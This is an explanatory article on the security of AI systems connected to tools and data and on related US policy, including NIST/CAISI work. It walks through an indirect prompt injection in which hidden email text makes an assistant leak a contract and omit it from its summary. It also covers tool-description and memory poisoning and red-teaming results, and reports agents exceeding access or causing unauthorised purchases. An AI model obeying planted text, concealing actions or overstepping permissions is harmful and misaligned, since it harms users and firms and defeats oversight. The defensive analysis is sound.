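# Security of AI systems connected to tools and data in national AI policy

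## Models, connected systems and the bodies that set security policy

The security of connected AI systems is a branch of computer security. It covers AI models connected to other software and data so that they can look up records, read mail, run code or carry out tasks from someone's account. A company can protect its model well and still have an insecure product, because many of the risks depend on what the model can access. Governments have policies on both models and the systems they connect to. In the United States, much of the technical detail comes from a standards agency with no regulatory power.

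### The model and the system around it

A model is a trained network that takes input, often text, and produces output. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, called weights, until the output suits the developer's purposes. On its own, a language model can only produce text, so it can describe opening a file or sending a message but cannot do either.

Developers work around this limit with additional software. One part gathers material for the model to read, such as the user's request, documents and search results. Another part checks the model's output for requests in an agreed format, such as a request to search a mailbox for the word "invoice". It then runs the matching program and returns the result to the model as input. A program that the model can call in this way is a tool. Common tools include mail clients, databases and code runners. The model, this software, and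 their data sources, tools and permissions make up a connected AI system.

Some connected systems are also agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a formal call for public comment, defines an AI agent system as having at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The actions are discretionary in that the model's output determines which function runs when, whereas in conventional software a programmer decides this in advance. NIST adds that agents plan, that one system can contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them, and that organisations can deploy agents with little or no human oversight.

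NIST also limited its questions to systems whose actions "affect external state", meaning they leave persistent changes outside the system itself. A chatbot that searches the staff handbook and answers questions about holiday rules is therefore a connected system but not an agent. An assistant that reads the same handbook and then files the leave request is an agent. Adding a tool for filing requests would make the chatbot an agent too, without any change to the model.

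A policy can address the model, the system, or both. The model's weights need protection because anyone who copies them can run the model without the safeguards its developer placed around it. The training data needs protection because someone who tampers with it can plant behaviour that appears much later; NIST lists data poisoning and deliberate backdoors among the risks. The finished model also needs some resistance to manipulation, because people will write input meant to make it act against its instructions.

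The system's side looks more like ordinary IT security:

- Permissions settle what the system may do, for instance read a mailbox but delete nothing from it.
- Data flows determine which outside content reaches the model and where the output can go afterwards.
- Connectors are the software links to each tool or data source, and each is a piece of code that somebody has to maintain.
- Identities settle whose access the system inherits, since it has to act either from an employee's account or from one of its own.
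- Logs record what the system did. Without them nobody can reconstruct an incident.

Two firms that use the same model for a mail assistant can face different risks that no test of the model alone would reveal. Suppose the assistant can only write drafts at one firm but can also send mail at the other. If someone manipulates the model, an employee at the first firm can discard the strange draft, while the second firm's assistant may already have sent confidential mail outside the firm.

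The model's developer controls its weights and training, but the firm that deploys the assistant usually chooses its permissions. A rule that applies only to developers will not cover that choice. NIST touched on this gap when it asked what documentation model developers could give to the companies that build agents on top of their models.

Connected AI systems share many weaknesses with other software, such as faults in authentication or memory handling. NIST set those aside in its call for comment, announced in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, and focused on the distinct risks of "combining AI model outputs with the functionality of software systems". These include attacks from outside and cases where a model that nobody has tampered with pursues its task in a harmful way.

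### Three kinds of control

NIST sorts safeguards into three kinds. Model-level controls are built into the model, for example by training it to resist indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the system reads. Agent system-level controls are built into the software around the model, which can, for example, withhold the delete tool from a mail assistant so that it cannot delete anything. Human oversight controls require a person to take part in an action, such as an employee who must approve a payment prepared by the assistant before the money moves.

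Model training, tool restrictions and human approval fail in different ways. Training a model to resist hidden instructions makes attacks less likely to succeed, but the next one still may. Withholding the delete tool prevents deletion whatever the model outputs, provided no other tool can do the same thing, but it makes the assistant less useful. Approval works only if the employee reads each request carefully, which they may not do after clicking through forty similar ones that morning.

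NIST's categories are imprecise. It puts prompt engineering (writing standing instructions for the model) at the system level, although such instructions help only as far as the model follows them. It puts network access permissions under human oversight, although software can enforce them without a person. A safeguard's category probably matters less than whether the safeguard still works after an attacker has fooled the model. A network block still works in that case, unlike a standing instruction.

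NIST notes that organisations already borrow some of these safeguards from established security practice, above all the rule of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task needs.

### Policy instruments, from weakest to strongest

Governments can promote such controls in several ways, which differ mainly in who has to comply. The list below ranks them by how strongly they bind a private company.

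A national strategy consists of aims and recommendations, which change nothing until an agency acts on them. The current American strategy is the AI Action Plan of July 2025. President Trump had signed an order that January giving three White House officials 180 days to develop a plan (Federal Register, 2025). The final text drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's hearing briefing paper, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting and oversees how agencies carry out the plan.

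Voluntary guidance gives companies practical advice that they are not required to follow. The best-known American example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for finding and managing the risks of AI systems.

A technical standard is more exact than guidance. It states requirements precisely enough that a buyer can ask for a product that meets them and a tester can check whether it does. Most standards are also voluntary, but they become binding when a contract or statute refers to them.

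An executive order binds the agencies under the president and reaches companies only through what those agencies then do. The order closest to this subject is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it requires agencies to harden federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and work with the private sector to strengthen AI security. Under the order's closing clauses, agencies carry it out only within existing law and as far as Congress has provided the money, and it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. A later president can also revoke it.

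The government uses its position as a customer when it sets procurement rules. In July 2025, Trump ordered agency heads to buy only large language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee notes that developers may comply by releasing certain information about the model, such as its evaluations. A company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell, though this would be expensive for a large supplier. This rule concerns what a model produces, but the government could also use its contracts to set conditions on permissions or logs.

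Law has the most force because courts enforce it and it can bind companies that sell nothing to the government. But a law can also require an agency to write voluntary guidance. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress required NIST to create the Risk Management Framework, which nobody else is legally required to follow.

### What NIST can and cannot do

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, conducts research, develops measurements and tests, and writes guidelines. It cites two statutes for its work on agents. One provides for measurement research and best practices for AI systems, expressly including their safety and robustness to adversarial attacks (15 U.S.C. 278h-1). The other covers older and more general functions, such as compiling data, acting as a clearinghouse for scientific information and helping industry improve product quality (15 U.S.C. 272).

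NIST cannot require a company to adopt its guidance, fine one that ignores it, or keep an unsafe product off the market. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, compares AI oversight with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. By contrast, the government has largely left the AI industry to police itself, according to the story.

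NIST can make research agreements with companies, and in February 2025 Scale AI announced one with NIST's AI centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes its first result, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on it. They answered about half of the questions correctly, the best of them about 67%, and they mostly went on answering even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The benchmark is useful to government testers, but it measures only the model, not what the model could reach once a company had connected it to a laboratory's ordering system.

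### CAISI and its three names

The centre in that agreement is the part of NIST most relevant here, and it has had three names in three years. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Lutnick presented this as a break with the past, saying "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

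The change was smaller than it appeared, at least legally, because the institute's arrangements with companies had been voluntary from the start. CAISI stayed inside NIST, and Lutnick gave it six tasks. Most involve measuring what American and foreign AI can do, with attention to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The security of connected systems falls mainly under the task of writing guidance on how to test and improve the security of AI systems, which is the basis for CAISI's work on agents.

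The third name followed from a change in federal vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), numbered 14434 according to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026). Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The order exempts old rules, contracts and grants, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

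The order defines the new term, "superintelligence" (SI), as whatever the US Code already counts as artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. This can confuse readers from the technology industry, where "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A federal document on "SI systems" may well be about quite modest software. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, Dickey expects organisations to have to manage two vocabularies, since statutes, state laws and contracts still use "AI". The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislation on a definition of the new term and on possible changes to the old one in existing statutes.

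By the next day, NIST had retitled a 2017 topic page *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). Elsewhere, the new term is used inconsistently. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both the old and new terms on one State Department page and "AI" in half of the 12 project titles in an Energy Department announcement. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

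CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but kept the same job. The mandate on NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the six tasks of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

It is less certain that the centre is well placed to do that job. In November 2026, ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It had no permanent leader. One director had lasted a few days in April and the next a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could soften the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring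 it more prominence and money.

The same story reported that the centre was no longer publishing its research. Congress had begun to ask why in August. The centre has since resumed some publication, and on 24 November it opened a draft for public comment until 22 February 2027. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is about how to measure the help that a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows.

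## How a connection to tools and data becomes a way in

Anyone who can email an employee can put text in front of that employee's AI assistant. If the assistant can also open files and send messages, the sender may be able to use those functions by putting instructions in the email, without stealing a password or breaking into any software. This is a form of indirect prompt injection. It is called agent hijacking when the injection makes an agent carry out the attacker's task.

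### One email, step by step

Suppose a firm gives its staff an AI assistant that can read mail, open files on the shared drive and send messages. It works from each employee's own account. An employee in purchasing asks it to summarise the new mail and list anything that needs an answer.

One of the messages comes from a stranger asking about an unpaid invoice. Below the question is a paragraph in white text on a white background, which the assistant can read but the employee can't see. It contains instructions to find the firm's contract with its main supplier and send it to an outside address. The virus scanner lets the message through because it contains no virus. The firm could have stopped the attack at this point by keeping strangers' mail away from the assistant, or by removing text that a human reader cannot see. But the first measure would also block the many legitimate messages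 a purchasing department gets from strangers, and the second fails if the attacker writes the instructions in visible text, worded like a routine request.

Next, the assistant's software joins the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the new mail into one long text, which becomes the model's input. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes hijacking as a new form of an old security problem and traces it to this mixing of trusted instructions with outside data.

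Web developers faced an earlier version of this problem. Attackers typed database commands into the name field of a form, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. Developers can put markers around an email and add a warning that everything between them is only information, but the markers and the warning are more text in the same input. Training makes the model likely to follow the warning but does not guarantee it.

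It is harder for the assistant to tell which instructions to obey because mail is full of legitimate ones. "Please send the revised quote by Thursday" belongs in the employee's summary, and on another day she might want the assistant to act on it. Whether the assistant should obey a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the employee asked for, which the wording alone may not reveal.

A system-level control for this step keeps the model that reads the mail away from the tools. One model sees only the employee's request and plans the work. A second model, which has no tools, reads the mail and returns a summary, which the software treats only as data. The hidden paragraph can still distort the summary, but it cannot add a step to the plan. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) cites two published designs that apply system security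 principles. CaMeL separates planning from reading much as described here, and FIDES labels data by origin and sensitivity and checks the labels before the agent acts.

Suppose the firm uses neither, and the model follows the hidden paragraph. It outputs a request to search the shared drive for the supplier contract. The software checks whether the employee's account may open the file, and opens it because the employee works with the contract every week and has access. Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy, because it has been tricked into using its authority for someone who has none. Least privilege would have stopped the attack here. Summarising mail requires access only to the mailbox, so the software could have withheld access to the shared drive until the employee asked for something that needed it.

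The model then calls the mail tool to send the contract to the outside address, and the tool sends it. Several controls would have worked at this step. The firm could have limited the assistant to recipients inside the company, or had the software hold outgoing mail until the employee had seen the real recipient and attachment. It could also have set a data-flow rule that nothing from the contracts folder may leave the company once text from an outsider has entered the session, which would work even if nobody noticed the attack.

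Finally, the model writes the summary the employee asked for, which mentions the invoice question but leaves out the message the model has just sent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this concealment as a danger in its own right, because users tend to see only the final response. Most agent products show a history of tool calls, but it is usually too long and complex for people to check. By this stage the contract has already been sent, but the firm can still have the mail software, rather than the model, notify the employee of every message sent in her name, and have a monitoring program stop the account before it sends a second file.

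Without the file and send tools, the assistant could still do harm through permissions that few administrators would think to restrict, such as marking email as read. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' test scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. Hidden text in a marketing message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

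Such attacks also work outside test environments. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant, had a flaw named EchoLeak, which the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists as CVE-2025-32711. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the flaw showed an indirect injection could take data out of the product with no action by the user. Advising staff not to click on suspicious links would therefore not have helped. In academic publishing, authors have tried a cruder version, putting instructions in their papers that ask any AI reviewer for a favourable review.

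### Other ways in

Besides email, outside text can reach a model through tool descriptions. The model chooses between tools by reading these descriptions, usually a few sentences by whoever made each tool. The maker of a currency converter could add a line telling the model to send the text of recent emails along with each amount to convert. The employee would see only the converter's name in a menu. The line might work even if she never used the converter, since many assistants load every description at the start of a session. The maker could also publish an honest description and change it once the firm has approved the tool. To guard against this, the firm can approve one exact version and have its software reject any other. This takes some discipline when a firm uses tools from many suppliers, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools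 and data sources, makes easy.

Public marketplaces offer add-ons that bundle tools, program code and ready-made instructions. A malicious add-on may not need prompt injection, because its own code can copy passwords from an employee's computer while the model does exactly what she asked. Even a model that resisted every injection would not prevent this. Browser extensions and phone apps carry the same risk, and the remedies are similar. A firm can keep a list of approved add-ons, run each one in isolation and give it as little access as possible.

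Many assistants also keep notes between sessions, for example that an employee prefers short summaries. If an injection gets the model to save a false note, such as a new address for invoices, later sessions may treat it as the employee's own request. Deleting the email that carried the injection does not delete the note. The harm may come weeks after the attack, which makes the cause hard to find. Software can reduce this risk by recording where each note came from and by refusing to save new notes while the session contains outside text.

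Agents can also pass injections to one another. Dziemian and colleagues cite research on worms, attacks that copy themselves from agent to agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, includes a test with a simulated message board full of improper requests, such as requests to disclose private information. The agent's browsing task did not involve the board. The older GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

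An agent can cause harm even when no one is attacking it, for example by misreading a vague request, picking the wrong one of two similar files or trying to get around an access restriction. During security tests in 2026, models from several companies entered outside systems that they should not have entered. OpenAI tested for more ordinary failures of this kind in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions but always a safe way to finish the task. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4%.

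OpenAI then gave the models a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when to stop and ask the user. Sol's rate fell to 8.0% but Astra's only to 3.0%, and Astra's rate of data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). Because the policy works only if the model follows it, it is weaker than software that holds a payment until someone approves it. Training against injection would not prevent these cases either, since nobody injected anything. A spending limit would apply whether the model made a mistake or was hijacked.

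### Measuring how often attacks succeed

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate depends heavily on who attacks and how, as CAISI found in early 2025. CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the models most resistant to hijacking at the time. It used AgentDojo, an open-source test from researchers at ETH Zurich in which an agent performs tasks in simulated workplaces and encounters planted instructions.

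The strongest attack already in circulation succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then held a red-teaming exercise, in which testers act as attackers. They developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about a particular workplace. The 11% figure measured how well the model handled attacks that its developer could already have seen. The model is long out of date, but tests that use only known attacks still have this limitation.

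Public competitions bring in more attackers. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such tests, ran one in late 2025 with support from the UK institute and several AI developers, and CAISI helped analyse the results. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. A participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as a web page or a comment in a code file, and had to get the agent to take a specified harmful action while keeping any sign of it out of the agent's answer. Software checked the action in most scenarios, and a second judge scored the answer.

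CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that attackers hijacked every model at least once, but also that the models differed sharply. Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). More capable models were not reliably safer, as the correlation between capability and attack success was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance.

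Despite the 0.5% figure, attackers got through Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They got through Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A firm deciding whether to connect an agent to its payment system probably cares more about whether a determined attacker can get in at all than about how many attempts fail first.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as a measure of a real deployment's security. Participants could see the whole conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker would have to find out or guess. But they got only one turn with the agent, so they could not build up an attack over several exchanges.

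CAISI also works with developers directly. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that CAISI and the UK institute had helped the two companies find security problems in their advanced systems. Both companies described specific improvements they made as a result. The announcement is evidence that government testers can find faults worth fixing, but NIST gave no success rates, so readers cannot tell from it how secure the products became.

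On some tests, attacks succeed much less often against newer models. OpenAI had Gray Swan run 1,810 attacks from its early 2026 competitions against GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with 15 tries per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. Cross reports 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

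Smaller and older models do considerably worse. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, found that 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent on average. Only 8.4% of the attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when hostile text was present. An attacker may therefore be able to disrupt a firm's work without hijacking the agent.

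In the hardest recent test, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios in which an agent has two unrelated sets of tools and a job that needs only one of them. The last tool result contains a planted instruction to use the other set. For example, an agent booking a chemistry tutor is told to log someone's blood pressure. The requested calls are deliberately mostly harmless, because a harmless request tests only whether the model ignores instructions from people with no right to give them. A model might refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, yet follow any other instruction from a stranger.

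Eight pairs of AI agents carried out the attack. They could see how each attempt scored, look up the best attempts so far and leave notes for one another, with up to 320 queries per scenario. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted the strongest attacker, a swarm running on Gemini 4 Argon.

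| Model under attack | Held out for 150 queries | Held out for the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is clearly the most robust model here, yet the swarm succeeded in about a third of scenarios. Attacks from the Gray Swan competitions succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Part of this gap comes from the harmless goals and the large number of queries, so neither figure is the model's true attack success rate. But as in CAISI's test nearly two years earlier, a low success rate for existing attacks poorly predicted how the model would do against new ones.

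### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1−(1−p)^k. A model that resists 99% of attacks therefore has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

The formula also shows why small gains in resistance matter near 100%. At the 96.23% resistance of OpenAI's earlier model, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 18 independent attempts. At Astra's 99.79%, it would take about 330, roughly eighteen times as many, though the two rates differ by only three and a half percentage points. Here k is the number of attacks, not emails, so a firm that receives thousands of legitimate emails a day may face only a few attempts a month.

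Repeated attack attempts are rarely independent in practice. CAISI ran each of five attacks 25 times, including one that sent phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%. The average combines tasks with different success rates. For example, if four hypothetical attacks each succeeded 71% of the time and a fifth never did, the average would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25, and more attempts would not raise it. CAISI's success rates did vary widely by task, as did the potential harm, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's largest files.

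The success rate of attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 flattens in the same way over more attempts. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 safety document, reports that attacks on the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts were independent, the rate by the 200th would again be almost 100%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

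Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure makes the next attempt better. In Google DeepMind's test, attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full 320. If the chance of success per query had stayed the same, they would have succeeded in about 26. The difference is small enough to be partly luck, but it is consistent with a swarm of agents building on one another's best attempts.

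Successful attacks can also be repeated. When Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, although only about 1% of new attempts against the Claude models succeeded. An attacker can therefore search for one message that works and then send it to every firm that uses the same model, so those firms may all be vulnerable at the same time.

A firm can reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets (k) as well as the chance that each attempt succeeds (p). Software can limit how many messages from one sender reach the assistant, or suspend the assistant after a few suspicious tool calls. Most published tests leave out such measures and let the attacker keep trying until the budget runs out.

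### Better models or stronger limits around them

Developers have good reasons to keep working on the model. Models have improved, with Gemini 4 Argon resisting 87% of scenarios in a test where Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 3%. A better model also helps every customer, including small firms with nobody to configure permissions. And some harm is hard to prevent in any other way. Software can stop an assistant from sending mail, but it cannot easily detect when marking a message as read will make someone miss a deadline. That takes some understanding of what the message says and what the user wants, which only the model has.

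Limits outside the model also have drawbacks. Employees may abandon a restricted assistant for a less restricted one, and requiring approval protects nobody once people stop reading the requests. Filters that scan for injections are often models themselves, so they can miss a new attack just as the assistant can. Kurakin and colleagues note that in 2025 another group of researchers broke twelve popular defences by adapting their attacks, raising success rates from nearly zero to over 90%.

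The evidence is against relying on the model alone for protection, because attackers can use better models too. In tests where attackers could not see its reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 queries in about 97% of scenarios or more against swarms of weaker models, but in only 87% against a swarm running on Argon itself. If this pattern continues, each new generation of models will strengthen both attackers and defenders, and nobody can assume that defenders will stay ahead.

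The competition also suggests that models share a weakness. One type of attack, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, needed only small changes to work in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had fooled Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models. Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to resist injections, but it was still in the group of openly available models that participants generally found easier to fool.

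Much of this advice comes from people who build models and have reason to want training to be enough to secure them. Kurakin and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, conclude that defences should "perhaps not rely on model-hardening alone". Dziemian and co-authors, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering them.

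How much outside protection a system needs depends on what it can do. For a chatbot that only answers questions about the staff handbook, a resistant model may well be enough, since a successful attack produces little more than a wrong answer. But if one attack in a thousand succeeds against the purchasing assistant, it could leak the firm's supplier contract. Training makes a successful attack less likely, while a rule that contracts never leave the company prevents that particular leak, as long as the rule covers every way of sending data out.

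### What a test of a model leaves open

A test result for a model is only a rough guide to the security of a product that uses it, because the result also depends on the environment and the safeguards. No attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in one environment, but about one attempt in six did in another. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the model's failure rate over 200 attempts in the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%. Safeguards made far more difference for a later model in a browser. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, they cut the success rate per attempt against Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%.

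A model's name may not show which safeguards it has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company offers in two forms. General users get the form with extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, and approved organisations can get the form without them.

Testing a model without its product's defences can make the product look less secure than it is. Kurakin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's defences outside the model switched on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Their attacker succeeded in 6 of them within 25 queries. Without those defences, swarms had beaten the same model in most scenarios of the main test. The experiment cannot show how much the defences contributed to this difference, because its attacker also had far fewer queries and had to achieve openly harmful goals.

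Model tests can also make a system look more secure than it is. They don't show whether an administrator gave the assistant access to the whole shared drive, whether an add-on contains malicious code, or whether anyone reads the logs. Most of the tests above plant hostile text in a message, web page or tool result, so a good score is little evidence that a system can resist poisoned memory or a tool description that changes after approval. The score also goes out of date quickly, since the firm may add a new tool the week after the test.

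Some testers have begun to attack whole products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week public contest in which Gray Swan pays people to find injections that work on production agents, including the software that normally surrounds the model. This should give a better idea of what customers receive, although the permissions each customer grants will still need testing on site.

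## What United States strategy says about models and about connected systems

The four most relevant texts are the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, a national security memorandum that President Trump signed three days later, and a September 2026 accord between the White House and six AI companies. Most of their security provisions deal with the model or with the networks and data centres it runs on. Some are broad enough to cover connected AI systems, but the plan, the order and the memorandum do not specify which tools a model may call or whose permissions it may use. For the purchasing assistant, those two choices determined whether a stranger's email could make the firm lose its supplier contract.

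The table sorts the main provisions by what they protect. "Wider network" means the computers, data centres and ordinary software around an AI system, including those of organisations that use no AI. Some provisions protect outsiders from the AI, for example by having an agency test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

| Text | Provision | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Action Plan | Research on robustness, control and interpretability | Model |
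| Action Plan | Help for AI developers against hackers and insiders | Model |
| Action Plan | Tests of frontier models for weapons and cyber risks | Outsiders, from the model |
| Action Plan | Tests of adversary countries' AI for backdoors and other flaws | Connected system and wider network |
| Action Plan | Evaluation guidelines for agencies, and testbeds in real-world settings | Model and connected system |
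| Action Plan | Secure-by-design AI with monitoring in safety-critical uses | Model and connected system |
| Action Plan | Military and intelligence standards for AI assurance | Model and connected system |
| Action Plan | Information-sharing centre and guidance on AI vulnerabilities | All three |
| Action Plan | AI in incident response plans | Connected system and wider network |
| Action Plan | Secure computing environments for AI work on restricted federal data | Connected system and wider network |
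| Action Plan | High-security data centres, and infrastructure free of adversaries' technology | Wider network |
| Order 14409 | Stronger cyber defence of federal systems | Wider network |
| Order 14409 | Clearinghouse for software flaws, and defensive tools for hospitals, banks and utilities | Wider network |
| Order 14409 | Classified benchmark and voluntary early access to models | Outsiders, from the model |
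| Order 14409 | Priority for prosecuting computer crime that involves AI | Wider network |
| Memorandum | Partnerships to protect frontier AI from theft and copying | Model and wider network |
| Memorandum | Contract terms against anyone disabling or secretly changing a system | Connected system |
| Memorandum | Baseline AI security practices | All three |
| Memorandum | Standard testing methods | Model and connected system |
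| Accord | Monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, with audits | Outsiders, from the model |
| Accord | Controls to keep models from entering systems in unintended ways | Outsiders, from a connected system |

Several of these placements are debatable because the wording is general enough for an agency to apply it to almost any part of an AI system.

### The AI Action Plan

The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy goals in it, and a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, describes them as nonbinding. Security comes up in all three pillars, in two senses. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* reports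 that the plan urges operators of critical infrastructure to defend themselves with AI, and also notes that attackers can hack and manipulate the AI.

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the plan's three pillars, names four threats to AI systems. Data poisoning is tampering with training data. Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a model misread them, such as a stop sign with stickers that cause a car's vision system to mistake it for a speed limit sign. Privacy attacks extract confidential information from a model, such as records from its training data. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that a particular signal triggers, and the plan raises them only in connection with AI from adversary countries.

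An attacker could use any of the four against a model that has no tools. The pillars contain nothing on prompt injection, connectors or agents, and the word "tools" in them mostly refers to AI products.

One sentence does come close to addressing the problem of the hostile email, by making the government responsible for protecting the AI systems it relies on against "spurious or malicious inputs". A hidden paragraph in a message is a malicious input, so an agency could reasonably read the sentence as covering indirect prompt injection. But the two actions that follow are for the Defense Department, which should keep refining its AI frameworks, and the intelligence agencies, which should publish a standard on AI assurance. An agency such as the Department of Agriculture gets no task under this heading.

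The plan recommends stronger protections where AI could endanger lives or homeland security. These systems should be secure by design, with protection built in from the start, and "instrumented to detect performance shifts" and possible attacks. This monitoring is a system-level control. If a water utility used AI to adjust its pumps, separate software could watch the settings and raise an alarm when they drifted, whether the cause was poisoned data or a hijacked agent. The plan does not include limits that would keep the AI from choosing a dangerous setting. It assigns the Department of Homeland Security to advise companies on fixing and responding to AI-specific weaknesses, but companies have usually decided what their systems may do before they receive this advice.

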